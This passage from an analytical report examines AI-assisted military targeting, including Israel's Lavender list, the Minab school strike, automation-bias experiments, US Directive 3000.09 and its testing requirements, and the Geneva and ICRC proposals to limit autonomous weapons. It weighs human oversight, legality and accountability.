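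The army knew that the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI. Some of the people the software marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reports that the error rate came from an intelligence unit's check of a random sample of the software's predictions. The unit found 90 per cent of them accurate, and the army then approved extensive use of the software.

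The 10 per cent error rate must refer to the people on the list, because 10 per cent of Gaza's more than two million residents would be some 200,000 people, far more than the 37,000 listed. At that rate, about 3,700 of those listed did not belong there, which is roughly how many errors the approving officers had to catch. It is not a count of people killed by mistake, because the army did not necessarily attack all 3,700.

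Checking that a target was male would have caught few of the errors. If 20 per cent of the people wrongly listed were women, perhaps because some militants' wives were using their husbands' old phones, the check would remove them but leave the other 80 per cent on the list. The list's accuracy would rise from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent.

A proper check would have taken much longer but would have been feasible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for a team of 50.

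### The Israeli military's account

UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April a military spokesman publicly defended the use of Lavender. But the Israeli military (IDF) described Lavender very differently in a written response to The Guardian.

| | The officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Marks people as suspected militants | Cross-references intelligence in a database. It does not predict who is a militant or list people the army may attack |
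| How people check its output | Often for about 20 seconds, in the first weeks | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Commanders assess each target individually |

Both accounts of the checking could be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what happened during a few weeks of the war. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024.

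The military's claim that it does not use AI to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

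A tool of this kind starts with people the military already suspects, looks for features they share, and searches the rest of the population for others with them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, suggests features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

Civilians in a war also do these things. A shopkeeper who has fled three times and borrowed his brother's phone could get a higher score than he would in peacetime, although he has nothing to do with the fighting. Human Rights Watch could not establish which data Lavender itself uses.

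Officers reportedly set the score above which the software marks someone as a target, so a longer list may reflect a commander's willingness to accept more mistakes. Kahn and colleagues interpret the controversy in roughly this way.

Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. There is good evidence that the military developed software to score people, but the evidence for the 20-second checks and the casualty allowances is weaker because it comes mainly from what officers told journalists.

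### A fixed allowance for civilian deaths

Whether an allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths is lawful depends on how officers use it. In 2003, the American threshold of thirty expected civilian deaths only determined who had to approve a strike. But if officers treat an allowance as permission, they approve any strike on a junior militant that is expected to kill no more civilians than the allowance. Nobody then makes the comparison the law requires, between the expected harm to civilians and what that particular strike would achieve.

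In the following invented examples, the allowance is 15 civilian deaths and every target is a junior militant.

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Under the allowance | Under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who guards an empty warehouse, asleep at home in a block of flats | 14 | Permitted | Very probably excessive |
| A man driving rockets to a launch site | 2 | Permitted | Probably lawful |
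| A man about to fire a rocket at a crowded shelter | 16 | Refused | Possibly lawful |

The allowance produces a doubtful result in the first case and possibly in the third, because it leaves out the military advantage. It also gives officers no reason to look for a less harmful way to attack. If the warehouse guard walks to work alone every morning, the duty of precautions may require the army to wait until he leaves the building.

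Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place. According to media reports, that place is often the person's family home, where an attack is likely to endanger more civilians than one on an empty road.

Mistaken identity makes the allowance for bystander deaths worse. If a strike kills someone who was never a militant, the attacker gains no military advantage from it. With an error rate of 10 per cent and 15 bystanders killed in each strike, ten of every 100 strikes would kill wrongly marked people, along with 150 bystanders, without any military advantage. Even if a planner reduced the expected advantage of every strike by a tenth to allow for this, she would still have to do everything feasible to verify each target, and an average error rate does not tell her whether a particular man is one of the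 mistakes.

The Israeli military says it does not make these assessments by category when approving individual strikes, so it and the officers disagree about what happened rather than about what the law requires.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September, and no public finding had established that AI caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that software decided on its own to attack the school.

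*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed officials on the investigation's findings. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that walls had separated it from the base by 2017, but the military's records still classified it as a Guard facility. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff later entered the site and other potential targets into Maven, targeting software made by Palantir, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day of the war.

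The officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed the rush to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and staff cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

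United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Until the Pentagon publishes its report, Minab is poor evidence about automation bias, because the old database entry could have misled a planner who used no AI.

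### Experiments on automated advice

Accounts from wars can't show how often people accept bad advice, because outsiders rarely know which advice was bad. In an experiment, researchers can control which advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

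Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

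These figures include some participants who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure the rate of automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice that might be more accurate than their own judgement.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer.

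| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong, adjusted for practice scores, age and other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The civilians hardly made this distinction. This is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that the cadets' training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers from one course and took the test three years after the civilians.

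According to the study, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust of AI a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they had already given the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, very close to the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

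Both kinds of error have killed people. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because the automated system misidentified aircraft and the crews' established practice was to follow its settings.

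Automation bias is likely to be stronger among officers reviewing target lists than in these experiments, for two reasons. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer with a list of suspects sees the software's answer first. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that people make more automation bias errors when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software can still reduce the total number of mistakes. If software is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, 5 per cent remain. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time and reviewers catch none of its errors, 2 per cent remain, although the reviewers then contribute nothing.

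### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, and also material that could reveal an error. An officer who studies the software's file for an hour will probably miss an error in the data behind it. In Minab, if the officials' account is right, a reviewer could not have found the analyst's 2019 note in the main database, however long they looked. A recent satellite image would have been more useful, because it showed a football pitch and painted walls.

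The reviewer should therefore have a source the software did not use and be able to see why the software proposed the target. If she can see that it marked a man largely because he changed address three times, she can check whether he was fleeing. An army could also have her form her own view before showing her the software's output, as in the experiments.

Software can also help check targets. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

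Training should cover the software's particular weaknesses as well as AI in general. An officer who knows that Lavender is wrong about one name in ten still doesn't know which names to doubt. It would help her more to know that most of the errors involve, for example, relatives who share a phone.

She also needs the authority to refuse without being punished for slowing things down. One Israeli officer quoted by Ynetnews said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with the operator's psychology. By the officers' account, the army had approved using Lavender's list without a thorough check, which fits this explanation better than automation bias. Training the officers to be more sceptical would have done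 little good unless the army also changed that policy.

An army could test its reviewers by adding the files of known civilians to a practice target list and counting how many they approve. If the reviewers approve 95 out of 100, they catch only one error in twenty. The test should use the same workload and deadlines as a real campaign, since a reviewer who catches most errors in a quiet week may catch very few when she has 300 names to clear before dark.

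The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also cautions against over-reliance on AI output, and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if monitoring means that an attack goes ahead unless someone objects, a distracted officer's failure to respond would no longer delay it. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this error because their participants never had to step in without a prompt.

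## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons: review and testing before use

A state can take years to examine a weapon before anyone uses it, while an officer checking a target list may have seconds for each name. The best-known public rules for examining weapons before use are in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Human Rights Watch criticises both versions but acknowledges that no country had published such a detailed policy before.

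The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without congressional approval. It binds the armed forces but not the CIA. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, but excludes mines.

### What the 2023 text requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. Under American policy, a commander who sends munitions after "tanks in this valley" is therefore using an autonomous weapon. This addresses the loophole raised in Geneva.

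*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still counts as having selected the targets.

The central requirement is that a weapon's design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by its commanders and operators. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each strike. Several other duties are more specific:

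- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand what the weapon is doing and know how to switch its functions on and off.
- Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.

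These duties are meant to minimise "unintended engagements", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Minimising them means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

Human Rights Watch objects that the 2012 definition covered force *resulting in damage* to unintended targets, while the 2023 definition covers only force *against* them. It fears that a weapon that accidentally damages civilian infrastructure would no longer count as failing. An official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. The objection seems overstated, because the 2023 definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

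### Senior review and its exceptions

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

The directive does not require this review for semi-autonomous weapons, for supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones by striking equipment, or for weapons that act against equipment by non-lethal means such as jamming. None of these exceptions covers an autonomous weapon that targets people.

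The deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch sees as a significant loophole. A weapon could then reach troops without the three officials having checked its test results. However, the waiver applies only to the senior review, and other paragraphs of the directive still require testing and a legal review.

It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch and other groups whether any had. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version of the directive had not made clear how to start a review, and that the 2023 version set out the procedure.

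### Legal review under Article 36

The directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I places a similar duty on states that have joined the Protocol. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. They consider the weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. They usually leave proportionality to the commander, because it depends on the particular attack.

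This division of labour works less well when software selects the target. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that the soldier holding it will stop firing when an enemy raises his hands, but a lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon has to ask what will stop the weapon. This may be its software, an operator, or a restriction on where the army may use it, and the lawyer can make approval conditional on any of these.

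The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are also outside it, so Article 36 does not bind them. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires reviews anyway. The ICRC argues that every state needs to review its weapons, because no state may use a weapon that international law prohibits, and a state can't know whether a weapon is prohibited without checking. The United States has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974. The Protocol does not require its members to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom compare them with American ones.

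### Weapons that change after the review

A review describes the weapon as it was when tested. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts software that learns from a fixed set of data with software that keeps learning after deployment. Testers can run the first kind through known situations and find its weaknesses. The second kind may behave differently after a month at the front, and an enemy could use camouflage or deception to teach it the wrong lesson. The article cites two recent cases in the war in Ukraine in which drones reportedly attacked without an operator, but it does not claim that either drone was learning in the field.

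New surroundings can cause similar problems even when the software stays the same. A system trained to recognise soldiers in dry summer fields may do much worse when they wear white in the snow.

The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This works reasonably well when somebody decides to change the weapon, but a weapon that keeps learning may change in many small steps, none of them substantial enough to require a new review. The simplest remedy is to prevent the weapon from learning in the field. Engineers would instead collect the new data, retrain and retest the software at home, and then send out an update. This takes longer, which is a disadvantage if the enemy changes tactics every week.

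### Testing for a wounded soldier

Suppose an army develops a munition that searches a battlefield for enemy infantry. It recognises soldiers well, but it mistakes an unconscious man for a sniper lying in wait.

The testers may not record this as a mistake. The commander intends to hit enemy soldiers, and the unconscious man is one. If the test data label each figure only as "enemy" or "civilian", a strike on him counts as a success. The directive does not specifically mention wounded or surrendering soldiers, but it requires commanders to be able to use the weapon in accordance with the law of war, which protects these soldiers. Somebody therefore has to turn that general duty into a test.

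| Stage | What the directive requires | What should happen in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for development | A preliminary legal review, test plans, and a design that accounts for risks to non-targets | Lawyers list wounded soldiers as non-targets, and the test plan includes them |
| Developmental testing | An assessment of the risk of failures | Engineers run the software on labelled recordings and find the error |
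| Operational testing | Realistic conditions and an adaptive enemy | Troops try the weapon on a range with smoke, dummies and enemies who pretend to be hurt |
| Approval for fielding | A complete legal review, and evidence that operators can use the weapon lawfully | Officials reject or restrict the weapon if the error remains |
| After fielding | Monitoring, and tests of any changes | Analysts check footage of strikes for wounded soldiers |

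Developmental testing is where the error should appear, because engineers can run thousands of recordings cheaply and still redesign the weapon. Combat footage alone would not be enough, since it rarely shows whether a motionless man was unconscious. The testers would need staged scenes in which they know the answer. The test set would have to include:

- unconscious men and snipers lying in the same positions
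- wounded men crawling to safety and soldiers crawling forward to attack
- wounded men who still have a rifle but cannot use it, and others who keep firing and so remain lawful targets
- soldiers who become helpless partway through the recording, for example because the weapon's first strike has injured them
- the same scenes at night, in rain, and with the man half hidden behind a wall

Doctors and military lawyers should agree on the labels. Some scenes would need the label "cannot tell", and the weapon would pass on those scenes only if it held fire or asked an operator.

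The testers should also report results for wounded soldiers separately, because a good average can hide errors involving them, as it can for people with crutches at a checkpoint. If only 20 of 1,000 scenes show a wounded soldier, a weapon that wrongly strikes all 20 can still score 98 per cent.

Twenty scenes are also too few to show that the weapon is safe. Even if it spared all 20 men, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would have to spare about 300 in a row to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. The scenes would also have to vary, because 300 recordings of one actor in one field would show little about how the weapon performs with other people or in other places.

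More data may not solve the problem, since an unconscious man and a sniper lying still can look identical. The army could then limit the munition to attacking vehicles, have a person approve each strike, or program it never to attack anyone lying still. Enemy snipers would soon exploit the last rule. The directive leaves officials to decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable, so a weapon could pass the senior review with a known error rate.

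### Whether "appropriate" needs a definition

Human Rights Watch's main criticism of the standard is that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard's wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting, including what the weapon does, how it might fail, and how much time there is to act.

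The officials have a point. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile and is not shooting at people, so a rule that suits it would make little sense for a munition that searches a town for fighters. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, also treats settings differently. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but opposes them in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

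Ramos's own experience shows the limits of human judgement too. In 2009 his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all seemed to indicate the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He believes software that flagged contradictions might have helped, as long as a person still made the decision.

A standard that depends on the setting can still include a minimum for each setting. The department could, for example, require a live video link and human approval for any strike on a person in a populated area. Without such minimums, it is hard to say what would lead a reviewer to conclude that a weapon allowed too little human judgement. Human Rights Watch would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

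### The 2026 revision

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

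The directive permits fully autonomous weapons once officials have approved them, so a contract that forbids such use adds a limit that the deputy secretary cannot waive. That limit is fragile, since the Pentagon can buy from another company. One can also reasonably object to letting a supplier decide how an elected government fights. But under a contract that allows "any lawful use", the only remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies, which the department can change.

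The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The revised doctrine envisages AI initiating actions and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. By early December no revised directive appeared to be public, so we cannot tell what has changed, if anything. The department may have finished the revision without announcing it, since it approved the new targeting doctrine without public disclosure.

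Meanwhile, the department is trying to field weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons to begin operating by October 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September memo that requires lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough to review a weapon that only shoots at drones, but it would leave little time to question the test data for one that shoots at people.

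The existing safeguards also appear to be understaffed. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring after deployment is how the department would discover problems that testing missed.

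Congress may write parts of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a database of failures and near misses. The database could show whether weapons repeatedly mistake wounded soldiers for active ones, if someone recognises and reports the mistakes. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work as expected, but according to Liang, this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

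Senator Mark Kelly wanted to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force, and the committee partly adopted his proposal (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive but leaves more of the details to the department.

In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill on which the committee based most of its text, and he will be well placed to propose the provisions again if the current Congress drops them.

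## The Geneva draft text and the Red Cross proposal: limits on targets, place and time

The American directive binds one country's armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. International rules would cover other armies and be harder to change. Diplomats in Geneva have had two sets of possible rules to consider, the ICRC's proposal for a treaty and a list of "elements" that the expert group on autonomous weapons worked out over three years and adopted in September 2026.

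The ICRC would deal with misreading mostly by keeping autonomous weapons away from people, so that it matters less whether a machine can understand them. The expert group's text relies mostly on commanders to exercise judgement and control over the weapon.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban and limit

The first of the ICRC's two proposed bans covers unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC's main example is a weapon that keeps learning after activation. Existing law may already prohibit some of these weapons, because an attacker who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot limit them as the law requires.

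The second ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers wording for it. The ban would apply to any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of a mine. It would also apply if the target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

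That last phrase matters because a weapon can find a person without detecting a body. Its profile might be the radar reflection of a rifle or the signal from a particular mobile phone, and the phrase would probably cover both. It would not protect the crew of a tank, because the profile describes the tank.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, so the ban makes no exception for a battlefield without civilians. The ICRC also worries that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. The UN human rights office has given a similar warning about armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

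All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within four limits:

- They could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.
- They could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale.
- Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

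### The expert group's text in December 2025

The GGE on LAWS worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. Every clause in the 18 December 2025 version was provisional until states agreed on all of them.

| Subject | ICRC proposal | Expert group, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | A ban | A ban on use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires |
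| Weapons that target people | A ban | No ban, but attacks on civilians are prohibited |
| Lawful targets | Only military objectives by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" |
| Place | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | States should set a "defined perimeter" |
| Time and scale | Strict limits | States should limit duration, area, types of target and number of strikes |
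| Supervision | Effective supervision and timely intervention | Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" |
| Stopping the weapon | Deactivation, with self-destruction where necessary | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism |

The December version of the text used "prohibited" mainly for things the law of war already forbids, such as weapons that nobody could use lawfully. For most of the practical measures, it used "should". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations instead. Additional Protocol I already requires its members to carry out legal reviews.

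The measures under "context-appropriate human judgement and control" included a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, and enough restrictions for users to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. States were also to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission. The measures did not require a person to approve each strike.

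The commander who sends munitions after requisitioned lorries in a valley could probably meet most of these requirements. She has limited the attack to eight kilometres of road and four hours. She could also cap the number of strikes, assess the attack's legality at 05:00, and set the munitions to destroy themselves when the time runs out. Read literally, "and/or" would not require a way to call them off.

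The ICRC's rules would bar her from launching the weapon, because a lorry is not a military objective by nature. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying ordinary passengers.

The December text might also have stopped her, depending on how the phrase "military objects" is read. The Protocol's term is "military *objectives*", which includes a lorry while soldiers are using it. The ICRC reads the clause as limiting targets to military objectives by nature, but a government that wanted to attack lorries could argue that the phrase covers anything the enemy is using for military purposes.

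The December text does not mention surrender, wounds, disability or mental harm. It does require compliance with the law of war, which protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, and it calls for states to prevent and mitigate bias in data sets, which could help disabled civilians. It also recommends realistic simulations, but does not specify which people they should include. Naming wounded and surrendering soldiers in the testing clause would make it harder for testers to overlook them, though a general text arguably need not list every protected group.

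### What changed before September

According to a document list from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, another rolling text followed the December version in June 2026, then draft reports on 7 July and 3 September, and then the final report.

The July draft no longer contained the clause on military objects. In its August working paper, the ICRC said that this removal and the lack of a ban on targeting people together significantly undermined the text. It proposed adding the words "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". The July draft did require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the December version had not.

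On 3 September the chair presented his revised draft, from which he had deleted a paragraph about manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the draft.

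More went in the last two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists these changes in the final version:

- It no longer refers to the design and development of weapons.
- It covers only the law of war, not international law as a whole.
- It omits ethical considerations.
- It omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

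Human Rights Watch says that countries including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text, but it still considers the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The final version defines the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the law of war, and affirms that compliance requires human judgement and control.

There is no sign that the group restored the limit on targets. Neither the chair's summary of his September changes nor Human Rights Watch's account of the final text mentions its return or any new reference to surrender, wounds, disability or mental harm. Such summaries can leave out a short phrase, so this is not conclusive. But at a meeting the following week, Panama complained that the report lacked critical elements for protecting victims of armed conflict and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, according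 to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

France was happier with the outcome but said several subjects were missing and needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, technical standards for tests, and how accountability would work in practice.

### How limits can replace understanding

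The ICRC's limits are meant to ensure that a machine seldom encounters people whose fear, pain or surrender it would need to recognise, and they do not require it to be able to do so.

| Person at risk | The limit that would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A deaf man approaching a checkpoint | Ban on weapons that target people | A soldier may misread him too |
| A soldier raising his hands in a trench | The same ban | The same |
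| Families in a requisitioned lorry after its return | Only military objectives by nature | Their lorry may be next to a tank |
| A girl watching a strike from her window | Only places without civilians | Planners may wrongly believe the flats are empty |
| A tank crew trying to surrender | Supervision | Nobody may be watching, or the link may fail |

The expected number of wrongful strikes is roughly the number of encounters, multiplied by the share of them that involve someone or something protected, multiplied by the weapon's error rate. Better software reduces only the last of these. Suppose a weapon searches a town, observes 1,000 people, 980 of them protected, and wrongly strikes 1 per cent of those. That is 9.8 wrongful strikes. A second weapon hunts tanks along a desert track for an hour and meets 20 vehicles, one of them civilian. Even if it wrongly strikes 10 per cent of civilian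 vehicles, the expected number is 0.1. Its software is ten times worse, but it makes about a hundredth as many wrongful strikes. (The figures are invented.)

The limits also make the commander's task easier, because if the weapon is used only where there are no crowds, she does not have to predict how a frightened crowd will behave.

These limits depend on human knowledge. Somebody has to establish that an area is empty of civilians, and outdated records can be as dangerous as they apparently were in Minab. Target profiles can also fail when they cover only objects that are military by nature. An army may build its armoured ambulances on the same hull as its troop carriers, and the law protects the ambulances. If the only visible difference is a red cross covered in mud, the weapon could mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

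An enemy could also exploit the limits by parking tanks in a town, where autonomous weapons would not be allowed to attack them. An army could still attack the tanks if a person chose each target, but it would lose the advantages of autonomy where jamming or a broken link might make autonomy most useful.

Read literally, the ban on use near civilians also goes too far. It would rule out an autonomous interceptor that shoots down rockets over a city, even though that weapon is meant to protect civilians. Falling debris may hurt people, but far fewer than the rocket would. A workable treaty would need an exception for defence against incoming projectiles, or a rule about civilians that depends on the kind of target.

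### Who is responsible when the machine misreads someone

Under the December text, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, and this responsibility cannot pass to machines. States must also investigate incidents that may involve violations, and should give operators understandable controls, guidance and training.

Convicting anyone of a crime is much harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and knowledge includes being aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The United States, Russia and Israel are not members of the court. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

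Suppose a munition kills a soldier who has just surrendered. A great deal depends on what the commander knew when she launched it.

| What the commander knew | Likely result for her |
|---|---|
| She chose the weapon because it would kill soldiers who surrendered | A war crime |
| Tests had shown that it ignores raised hands, and she was practically certain that some soldiers would surrender | Probably a war crime |
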